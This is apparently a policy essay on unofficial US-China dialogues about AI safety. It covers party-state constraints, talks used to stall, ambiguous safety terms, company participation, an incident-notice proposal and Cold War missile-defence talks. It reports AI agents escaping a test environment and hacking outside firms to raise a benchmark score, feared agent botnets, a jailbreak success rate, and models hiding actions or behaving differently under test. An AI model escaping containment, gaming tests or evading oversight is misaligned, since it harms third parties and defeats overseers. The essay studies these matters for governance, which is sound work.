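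In China, the state controls access and the penalties for speaking freely. The East Asian Institute observed that closer ties to the party-state often make an institute more prominent in policymaking and better known abroad, which gives foreign organisers a reason to choose the least independent partners. For example, Santoro (2022) noted in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that the Chinese partners in a long series of nuclear talks were affiliated with the armed forces and the Foreign Ministry. The authorities also tightened control over university scholars after 2016. According to Mokry, they restricted scholars' foreign travel and meetings with foreigners, and investigations and dismissals rose sharply from 2017. An AI researcher at a dialogue abroad therefore has good reason to stay close to the official position.

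Americans face a milder version of the dilemma, with pressure from both governments. In 2018 Senator Marco Rubio publicly asked why a Washington think tank had not publicised a Chinese speaker's ties to the Communist Party's United Front Work Department, which cultivates influence outside the party. According to the Hoover chapter, the think tank had planned to mention his party affiliation at the event, but he withdrew. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (June 2026) called it dangerous self-deception to treat Chinese scholars as equals in a free exchange of ideas. Organisers who depend on Washington's goodwill have to consider how such criticism would affect them.

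The Chinese government can also withhold access. It withdrew an offer to send Foreign Minister Wang Yi to speak at one American think tank because the think tank refused to disinvite a Taiwanese speaker from a separate event. American researchers found it much harder to interview Chinese officials and could no longer use many libraries and archives. One analyst moved a dialogue for young strategists out of China because of the political atmosphere. Still, American think tanks rejected most of the Chinese embassy's demands, often without consequences. Chinese scholars who defy the party face a greater risk than Americans who defy the embassy, since they may lose their jobs rather than a meeting.

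Kraft hoped that well-connected institutes could work with more critical outside groups and pass on their ideas. An AI dialogue could try this by asking independent scientists to write a technical paper for former officials to discuss. Chinese scientists would still need permission to take part.

### What happens while the talks continue

The third argument is that talks can become a substitute for action. A government can use a dialogue to postpone a decision, obtain a concession or look responsible without changing its policy.

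Unofficial American-Chinese nuclear talks are the most troubling precedent. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million over 15 years on track 1.5 meetings, according to the Center for Global Security Research, part of an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The American side hoped the meetings would lead to official talks. *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2015), a report on the ninth round of one series, was subtitled "Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue". Pacific Forum's *In Search of Organizing Principle* (2017) recorded that American participants were still complaining that China refused an official dialogue.

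The agency eventually stopped funding the meetings. The Center for Global Security Research dated the decision to 2019 and blamed declining Chinese participation and China's refusal of official talks. The Cipher Brief's *What the Chinese Think They Know About US Nuclear Strategy* dated it to March 2020 and said China had refused three-way arms control talks with the United States and Russia. On either account, 15 years of meetings had not produced the official dialogue the Americans wanted.

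Participants may also gain from a meeting that achieves nothing. One Chinese think-tank director told an American analyst that his university's party secretary had given him a bonus of several hundred thousand dollars for bringing a prestigious delegation of Western experts to China. Kimmel thought that both Washington and Beijing might also want to talk without acting, for instance to add an item to a summit document or to stall binding rules.

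Even an agreement can leave behavior unchanged. During the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a line the two countries had set up for emergencies. The Chinese military didn't connect the call. The AI incident channel announced in September 2026 could also go unused if one side doesn't take the other's call.

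However, the delay argument holds only if the talks displaced something better, and nobody has shown that China would have accepted official nuclear talks sooner without the unofficial ones. Officials held very few meetings on nuclear weapons in those years, and the Center for Global Security Research called the unofficial series "essentially the only game in town". The series cost the Pentagon roughly $330,000 a year, which is little for nuclear policy.

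Unofficial exchanges also had one lasting effect, which was to train Chinese specialists in arms control. The Carnegie Endowment described in 2011 how foreign scientists had helped Chinese nuclear institutions to organise their own international dialogues and send young scientists abroad for training, at places such as Princeton and Sandia, an American nuclear laboratory. Most of the young scientists later played important roles in China's strategic dialogues with other countries. China would therefore have experienced people to send if its leaders ever wanted to negotiate, though that doesn't amount to arms control.

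Delay is more dangerous in AI, where several generations of models can appear while a group agrees on its agenda. Funders could limit this risk by adding a deadline to Rouhana's demand that goals be stated in advance. They might end their support if officials on both sides haven't answered a draft within two years.

### What the agreed words mean

The last argument applies even to dialogues that produce a text. In July 2026 Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American safety researcher may take "controllable" to mean that operators can shut a system down even if it resists, while a Chinese official may be thinking of technology that a foreign supplier can't cut off. Kimmel warned that such terms can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology and national security. The difference is easy to miss because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security".

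"Safe" has a political meaning as well. In 2024 China's internet regulator required chatbots to conform to "socialist values" and to the Communist Party's position on sensitive subjects, according to the Project Syndicate article. A model that refused to help build a biological weapon but freely criticised the party could therefore pass an American safety test and break Chinese rules.

Vague language lets governments agree without settling anything. After the Geneva talks in 2024, the Chinese statement said both sides recognized that AI "also poses risks", according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. More precise language can fail too. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets through cyberattacks "with the intent" of helping their own companies. Kimmel called the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither government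 trusted the other to judge intent.

But unofficial groups are well placed to work on definitions. The Asia-Pacific's official security forum had been unable to define "preventive diplomacy", roughly the effort to stop disputes from becoming armed conflicts. CSCAP, an unofficial group, held workshops on the term in Bangkok in 1999 and Singapore in 2000. The forum took up the resulting definition and principles in 2001 and credited CSCAP. This is a rare documented case of officials adopting an unofficial text, although defining a kind of diplomacy required governments to give up much less than limiting their AI industries would.

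Specialists may also agree on a meaning that others don't share. At the nuclear talks Pacific Forum described, Chinese participants said that strategic specialists in China understood one disputed term much as Americans did, which implied that people outside that small group might not. The participants also took the American use of the term as a sign that Washington wanted a constructive relationship, so they would have worried if the Americans had stopped using it, whatever its technical meaning.

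A dialogue on AI could avoid some of this trouble by stating testable requirements instead of using adjectives such as "controllable". For example, participants could specify that operators must be able to stop a model within a set time, and describe how to test whether they can.

### Narrow talks and export controls

Few sceptics of AI talks with China want to end them completely. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, proposed official talks limited to safety, combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations published his proposal, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, before the May 2026 summit.

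McGuire accepted that the United States and China would both suffer if a terrorist group used AI to make a biological weapon. But he argued that Beijing cares more about closing the gap with American AI, which he put at eight months, and treats safety talks as a way to gain technology. He thought talks could build relationships and prepare for later negotiations but couldn't change that priority. He saw three ways to change it. The United States could loosen its controls and hope that China would behave well, wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing into cooperating, or tighten the controls and widen its lead.

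He chose the third. Chinese companies were on course to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American companies that year, so he thought closing loopholes could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. If China feared American AI, he argued, it would want limits on both countries, and it would comply because superior American models could detect cheating.

The last step of McGuire's argument is the weakest. He wrote that an agreement made under current conditions would be impossible to verify, but didn't explain how better models would let the United States see what happens inside Chinese data centres. A wider gap might also make China less willing to negotiate. In Kimmel's reading of the nuclear case, China is racing for parity rather than negotiating controls from behind. McGuire's historical example doesn't clearly support him either. He noted that Washington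 and Moscow signed their first nuclear agreements nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but he credited the fright both sides had shared, which isn't the same as a growing American lead.

Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) also wanted narrow talks. He rejected a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, because China could keep the chips even if it later abandoned its promises. But he didn't make tighter controls a condition for progress, because he thought China had already begun to take extreme risks more seriously. He cited Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute that had developed its own tests for such risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his company's.

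Singer wanted the two countries to start with methods for testing models, including "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. He would keep some details secret, since leaks of sensitive knowledge are one way talks could do harm. IAPS's *Topics for track IIs*, an issue brief on unofficial dialogues about advanced AI, also acknowledged that such dialogues could plausibly be harmful as well as useful. Singer's colleague Matt Sheehan has argued for a modest approach he calls "AI safety in parallel".

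*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, supports dialogue but warns that it could drift toward enforceable limits on American companies, and that other countries could exploit those limits to catch up.

### Chinese suspicion of containment

McGuire recommends discussing safety while cutting off the technology that Chinese companies need, so a Chinese sceptic could quote his article as proof that American safety talk is meant to hold China back. According to the Project Syndicate article, many Chinese specialists in AI governance already saw the American approach in 2024 as disingenuous or as a plan to keep China in second place. The dangers seemed abstract or distant to them, whereas export controls were hurting Chinese companies at the time.

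Proposals to slow AI development can arouse the same suspicion. Kimmel discussed a plan under which countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He warned that Beijing may see such plans as covert containment. A pause would freeze the American lead, and a declaration might reveal how well China had coped with the export controls. A Chinese state-media article in 2026 accused Washington of mixing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. McGuire cited Chinese military strategists who apply similar reasoning to weapons. They describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

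Sun and Zhang (2024), who both worked at the Tsinghua center that convenes the dialogue with Brookings, made a more moderate version of the complaint in *AI*. They argued that the United States couldn't build trust by "engaging in dialogue while simultaneously engaging in suppression", but they wanted the talks to continue. They suggested that the two governments authorise unofficial meetings before official sessions to clarify what each side expects, and that participants meet again to review the results. Participants in authorised meetings would probably have better access to officials but less freedom to disagree with them, in line with Kraft's dilemma.

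The containment argument is weakest where a safety measure wouldn't slow China. A warning about a model that helps terrorists make weapons would protect Chinese cities too, and comparing test methods needn't reduce Chinese companies' access to chips. Some influential Chinese figures appear to accept this. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January 2026 for a revival of the official talks. At the Munich Security Conference the following month, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

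Fu is the former diplomat whom Hoover's interviewees accused of choosing sympathetic American partners. Her speech may reflect real concern about AI, an effort to improve China's image, or both. Americans would learn more if China gave up an advantage, for example if a Chinese company delayed a powerful model because it had failed a test that experts from both countries helped design.

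## Whether company staff should take part, and whose interests they serve

If a Chinese company delayed a powerful model because it failed a safety test, the company's managers would have to give up sales and its engineers would have to explain what went wrong. Unofficial dialogues seldom include either group. Concordia AI found in 2024 that few participants came from industry.

People who want more company staff to attend the dialogues argue that companies know things about their systems that outsiders don't, that they can change their practices without waiting for a treaty, and that engineers at rival firms struggle with similar failures. All three claims are at least partly true. But company staff have products to sell, can't commit a government, and may want rules that keep their own company ahead.

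### Technical knowledge and commercial motive

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Participants in a dialogue meant to prevent a repeat would need to know how the agents got out, what the logs recorded and how long it took anyone to notice. Retired diplomats can't answer those questions, and most academics have never run a system of that size.

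Engineers can also tell a group which of its ideas would work. Suppose the participants want developers to report every such escape within an hour. An engineer might point out that after an hour the company may not yet know whether an agent or a human intruder was responsible.

The objection to including company staff is that they choose what to share. An engineer can serve her employer without lying, by describing only the failures it has already fixed and recommending a test that its models already pass.

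In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised the question of motive after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was genuine but doubted that the industry should police itself.

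Independent evaluators could supply some of the same knowledge. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack. Amodei wants every frontier developer to give such evaluators "employee-like access" to its work. An evaluator who had watched training at several companies could describe common failures without a product to defend. They would still depend on those companies for access, though, so they might be careful about what they said.

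Company interests would still be present if company staff were kept out. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, complained in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that many people qualified to criticise Anthropic's views on China now work there or hope to. They include several former Biden administration officials, and organisers of unofficial talks like to invite former officials. A participant who hopes for a job at an AI company has a commercial motive that the guest list doesn't show, whereas the others know whose interests to allow for when a participant is an employee.

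### What a company can change, and what it can't promise

Companies can act quickly when they want to. In late September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, without needing any government to sign an agreement. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* quotes Altman as saying the next day, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model."

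Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, looked for topics that companies could start with. They compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the United States and China and excluded topics that were too sensitive. They suggested that international industry groups admit Chinese companies to their existing dialogues or create separate ones, particularly on content provenance (ways to show where a text or image came from). They also wanted companies and governments to explore technical standards for reliability and for adversarial testing (red teaming). Provenance is a more modest subject than loss of control, but companies in both countries could adopt a labelling standard without either government making a concession.

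Amodei's own plan shows how far a company can go alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to take long enough over safety work for outside evaluators to confirm that they had done it, but he didn't propose that they stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

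His plan has three steps:

1. Developers let independent evaluators work inside the company, check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed unilaterally to embedded evaluators, but it can't carry out the rest of the plan alone. Agreements among competitors on the speed of progress may need government help to be lawful, and only governments can make agreements with China. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, Amodei's proposals for China have four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

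*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that on 29 September President Trump promised he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. Later that day, when asked about cooperation with China, he said that the United States was ahead and asked, "Why would I want to do anything?" A Chinese participant who had heard an Anthropic employee argue for a slower pace earlier that month could have badly misunderstood American policy as a result.

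Chinese participants might also overestimate how closely American companies cooperate with their government. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Organisers would have to explain at the start that a company's promise covers only the company.

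Even that promise may not last. Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off slowing down together but each loses ground by slowing down alone. Their existing promises are also hard to compare. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) noted that nine of the twelve leading AI companies had set thresholds for when a model becomes powerful enough to need extra caution, but had no common benchmark, so two companies could both keep their promises and stop at very different points.

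A dialogue could help here, because engineers don't need anyone's authority to compare thresholds. Trump's policy makes this comparison more useful. Associated Press' *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that on the day he rejected limits on AI, he and the leaders of several technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews, and he praised their "self-policing". As long as Washington leaves most safety decisions to companies, a dialogue without them excludes the people who make those decisions.

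### Similar failures and unequal positions

Amodei wrote that companies across the industry, including his own, had seen incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI endorsed his essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express. They are competitors, so their agreement suggests that American developers face a common problem.

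The cross-border evidence is thinner. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an American government test of an older model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around safeguards, the model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Engineers in both countries are evidently working on the same weakness, and the Chinese engineers would have something to learn. But a rival government ran the test and a competitor publicised it, which is a poor way to start a conversation between colleagues.

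Leading companies might also use safety talks to protect their lead. The economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A suspicious reader could find much support for this concern in Anthropic's paper, published during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. It describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped "distillation attacks", in which Chinese companies use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules. In the other, the United States has done too little, Chinese models are nearly as good, and authoritarian governments help shape the rules.

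Anthropic supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts, but it thinks such dialogue is most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. It argues that companies in a close race release models sooner and test them less, and that governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. McGuire made a similar case for a wider American lead, which would also earn Anthropic money.

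Ding doubted that a large American lead would necessarily make AI safer. He cited a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues. In one version, adding competitors makes the outcome worse when capability is low and better when it is high. He also thought that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation Anthropic says it wants. He allowed that the controls might still be worth having, but wanted the company to admit the tradeoff.

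A different model gives reason to doubt that chip controls can make a slowdown safe. The New Indian Express described a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between a leader and a laggard. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on those values, both pause, both race, or both want to pause but fear the other will cheat. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up.

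The newspaper's commentator thought Amodei was worried about the sprinting laggard, since he wants the United States both to slow down and to keep chips from China. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, and cutting its chip supply doesn't change that belief. A two-player model can't establish what China would do. If the model is roughly right, though, there is good reason to invite engineers, because a Chinese developer is more likely to believe another developer's account of agents escaping than a diplomat's warning.

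Anthropic's motives are even harder to judge given the strategy Amodei (2026) described in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the company hopes to start a "race to the top" by showing that careful practices are possible and getting competitors to copy them. He conceded that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. A company would try to stay ahead whether it believed this or only wanted profits, so other participants can't learn much about Anthropic's motives from its policy on China. They could learn more from what it gives up. Amodei says the company has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and an organiser could ask for examples that outsiders can check.

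Participants can also judge a proposal without settling why someone made it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues wanted American policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries, and to avoid new regulatory bodies that could concentrate power in a few firms. Participants could apply both conditions to anything company staff suggest. But the paper also recommends extending the American lead over China, so a Chinese participant might want to draft new conditions.

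### Where five parties stand on four matters

Describing a dialogue as between "the Americans" and "the Chinese" hides much disagreement inside each country. The table compares the two governments, the developers in each country and chip sellers, mainly Nvidia. "Probably" marks a position inferred from a party's business or policy because none has been reported.

| Party | Pace of development | Chip exports to China | Open release of models | Disclosure of incidents |
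|---|---|---|---|---|
| American government | No slowdown | Conditional sales of second-tier chips; limits on the best | Promotes American AI abroad; condemns distillation | Agreed to a channel with China; relies on voluntary reviews at home |
| American developers | Anthropic and OpenAI favour pacing; Meta's chief plays down the danger | Anthropic wants tighter controls | Divided over how to treat the risks | Anthropic backs the channel and evaluators who report incidents |
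| Chip sellers | Nvidia's chief plays down the danger | Want to sell | Probably gain, since free models still need chips | Nvidia's chief stresses each company's own responsibility |
| Chinese government | Supports safety talks; state media attacked Amodei's plan | Wants access without American conditions, and its own chip industry | Probably gains when foreigners use Chinese models | Agreed to a channel with the United States |
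| Chinese developers | Worry about falling further behind | Want American chips | Often publish models, but increasingly keep the best private | Few publish even their safety tests |

Chip sales can give American and Chinese companies a shared interest. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that, around the time of Trump's May visit, Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, with up to 75,000 chips for each. Nvidia had a strong reason to sell, because China's share of its revenue had reportedly fallen from more than 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. Chinese developers had a strong reason to buy too, and Anthropic's paper quotes an executive at one large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of receiving such chips "huge, really huge".

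Both governments were less eager. The American rules required the seller to pay part of the revenue to the US government and to send the chips through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Beijing was also building up its own chip industry, which supplied more than 41 per cent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025. Nvidia had not delivered any H200s when the Fudan researchers wrote. Trump said the Chinese "want to develop their own". His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and overtake the United States.

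Nvidia and the Chinese developers were on one side, and Anthropic and Rubio were on the other. Trump had approved some sales, and Beijing was not sure it wanted them. If an American delegation included employees of both Nvidia and Anthropic, they would argue with each other in front of their Chinese counterparts. That could be useful, because the Chinese participants would see that American policy isn't a single plan to contain China, but they could also quote one company against the other.

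The alliances change when the subject is open release, the publication of a model's weights, because American supporters of open weights share an interest with the Chinese developers who publish theirs. Anthropic did not sign a July open letter defending the practice (Willison, 2026). In a statement three days later, the company warned that people could misuse published models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said it had never advocated a ban. American developers agree much more on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all condemned. Engineers from OpenAI and DeepSeek might therefore agree about how to contain agents but disagree about distillation.

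Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is closer to Trump than to Amodei on how fast AI should be developed. Amodei's views are close to those of Chinese researchers who worry about loss of control, except that he says a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026).

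Organisers can handle this by choosing participants separately for each subject. A meeting on containing agents needs developers from both countries but not chip sellers, who clearly belong at a meeting on chip exports. Participants should also say whom they are speaking for, because one person can change roles within a minute. An Anthropic researcher speaks for her profession when she explains how an agent hid its actions, and for her firm when she defends its release schedule. If she then argues for export controls, a Chinese listener may think she is speaking for the US government, although she has no authority to do so.

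### An incident notice, party by party

Suppose a dialogue drafts a rule for cases where AI agents break out of a test and damage computers in the other country. The developer would have to tell its own government within 24 hours, and that government would have to tell the other country's government within the next 24. The notice would include how the agents got in, what model they ran on, and what hardware the model used.

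The American government, which proposed the alert system, would want to receive such notices but would be less keen to send them, since each would reveal something about American capabilities to Beijing. Officials might also want a narrower rule, since Bessent said in May that the aim of the talks was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists. Both governments can blame terrorists for misusing a model, but a government that reports the escape of a company's own agents is admitting a failure at home.

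An American developer such as Anthropic would probably support the rule in public. Amodei has praised the new channel with China, but The New Indian Express counted three paragraphs on chips in his September essay and only one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. A company about to sell shares would want a narrow definition of a serious incident and would want its competitors to report under the same definition.

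It would object most to describing how the agents got in, because that could expose a weakness other attackers might use. Anthropic has argued that the Chinese government would have had first access to a Chinese model that matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at finding such weaknesses. Ding found some truth in this, because Chinese rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might apply, but it is unclear which organisations they cover. An American engineer who sent the details to a Chinese colleague couldn't be sure who else would read them.

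Chip sellers have a stake in whether the notice names the hardware involved. If it did, it could reveal that a Chinese developer had obtained American chips illegally. American prosecutors have already charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Nvidia would probably prefer a notice that left the hardware out. It might still welcome the rule itself, because a frightening, unexplained incident could lead to tighter controls on its sales.

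The Chinese government has agreed to the channel and would benefit from American warnings. It would probably insist on deciding what a Chinese company could report abroad. It would also dislike the hardware question, since the answer could show how well Chinese developers were coping with export controls.

Chinese engineers would gain a lot from technical detail about American failures, particularly if their own companies have less experience of testing, but their employers would have more to hide. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on export-controlled chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which current American law allows because it covers chip sales but not remote access. The draft doesn't say whether the country hosting the data centre should also be notified of an incident there.

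All five parties could probably accept a shorter notice. It would include the time of the incident, the systems affected, whether the agents were still running, and a person to call. It would leave out the hardware, the weakness the agents used and the model's abilities. Even this limited information would help with the problem from the Green-Land and Blue-Land exercise, in which one side had to persuade the other that nobody had ordered an attack. Engineers could exchange a fuller account of how the agents escaped once the developer had fixed the fault. An embedded evaluator could confirm the short notice to make it more believable, and a company could arrange this without a treaty.

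### Employees and their employers

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, six weeks before Amodei borrowed the phrase for his essay. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explained that they wanted the means to slow AI down if that became necessary. They weren't asking for an immediate slowdown.

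The letter is decent evidence that many people at rival companies share a worry. It is weaker evidence of what a typical employee thinks, because the signers chose themselves. Senior executives signed too, and Willison's list of prominent names includes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. When someone that senior speaks at a dialogue, it is hard to separate his professional opinion from his company's position.

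OpenAI also issued its own statement, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company believed the world might have to slow AI development "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. The employees had asked Washington to support an international effort. The difference in wording is small, but an unofficial dialogue with China fits the employees' request better than it fits the company's statement.

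On other subjects, employees have openly opposed their employers. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist American military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating the kind of arrangement Anthropic had refused, so these employees were siding with a competitor. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post reprinted in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026).

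Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, participants in a private meeting could learn things that no company would put in a statement. But he is one disillusioned former employee, and people may speak less freely to a foreign competitor than to a colleague. An employee at a dialogue may also own shares in her company, which may have paid for her flight.

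A similar gap may exist in China. According to Anthropic's paper, a growing number of researchers at Chinese AI companies are concerned about safety, but company practice hasn't caught up. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its Chinese competitors, but if its description is accurate, engineers from the two countries might agree on more than their employers would.

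A Chinese engineer who signed a public letter against her employer's practices would take a greater risk than an American one, given the party-state's control over what experts say. She could more safely discuss a technical question whose answer doesn't commit her company, such as how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Organisers who want her professional opinion could invite her by name, let her leave her employer off the participant list, and not ask her to sign anything.

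## Whether Cold War scientists' dialogues led to arms control

Soviet scientists who met Americans during the Cold War also answered to a party-state that could stop them from travelling or punish them for what they said. Defenders of unofficial dialogue still cite those meetings because arms control followed. They rely mostly on two cases. In the first, scientists from both countries argued about missile defences for years before their governments limited such defences by treaty in 1972. In the second, which began in 1986, American and Soviet scientists agreed to put seismometers near each country's main nuclear test site while their governments were disputing whether limits on testing could be verified.

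### Missile defences, 1964 to 1972

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, first met in 1957. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting, which followed a 1955 call by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein for an end to the arms race. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani tests the case for Pugwash claim by claim and finds that Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy at the time.

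A smaller forum, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, grew out of the conferences. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' archive guide *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*, the Ford Foundation began funding the group, under the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, in 1963. The two sides first met in June 1964 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, off the record. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, secured his academy's cooperation.

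The Americans came with an argument against anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which intercept incoming nuclear missiles. They thought such defences would speed up the arms race and make war more likely in a crisis. Suppose, as an invented example, that each country has 100 missiles and thinks it must be able to land 50 to deter the other. If one country builds a defence that can stop 60, its rival can land only 40 and will build more missiles. In a crisis, the country with the defence could strike first and destroy 80 of its rival's missiles on the ground. The rival would have only 20 left to fire back, and the defence could stop them all. So a defence that is too weak to stop a full attack may still give a country a reason to strike first.

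Soviet scientists found the case against missile defences strange, because they remembered the destruction of the Second World War and protecting cities seemed to them plainly moral. When the American engineer Jack Ruina argued for a ban on missile defences in 1964, the Soviet side opposed it. Millionshchikov later admitted that his side hadn't thought it necessary to analyse the idea.

Some of them seem to have reconsidered fairly soon. Rani cites two American scientists who met the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation before and after further informal talks in 1964 and thought the talks had made him more sympathetic. In *Arms Control Physics*, the physicist Frank von Hippel named Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, as two scientists who later helped persuade their government.

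The Soviet government took longer than its scientists to accept the American argument for limiting missile defences. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin refused to limit them. He saw offensive weapons as the problem, and defensive ones as a way to save lives. The Soviet scientists had been discussing the American argument for three years by then, so either they hadn't taken it to him or they hadn't persuaded him.

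Six months later the study group met in Moscow. Millionshchikov had hoped to host such a meeting in late 1966 but couldn't get clearance, according to an unevaluated American intelligence report, *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967). He got it a year later, which suggests that Soviet officials had become more interested in the subject. The American participants prepared with officials from the State Department and the arms control agency. Nearly all of them thought the most useful result would be to bring the Soviet government into the official talks Washington had already proposed (*Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967)).

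The confidential record of the Moscow meeting, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, only partly supports the usual account that American scientists taught Soviet ones to fear missile defences. Aleksandr Shchukin, a general and radio engineer, repeated at length that it was moral to improve defences at every level of armament. When the Americans suggested keeping defences too thin to upset the balance, he answered that such a system would be a "cobweb" and protect nobody.

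American scientists had earlier wanted to limit defensive weapons separately, but now they were willing to discuss them together with offensive weapons, as Moscow had long demanded. Jerome Wiesner, formerly President Kennedy's science adviser, said the US government was willing too. The shift pleased the Soviet participants, including Millionshchikov, who remarked on it.

His position is unclear. He said that if he took the American questions to a Soviet leader, he would be examined like a student, and he didn't yet have the answers. He may still have doubted the argument against defences, or he may have accepted it in 1964 and not wanted to say so in front of the observers in the back row. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists among these observers a colonel general from the General Staff, a first deputy defence minister and a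 KGB colonel. Their presence assured the scientists that their government was listening, but made it hard for them to speak freely.

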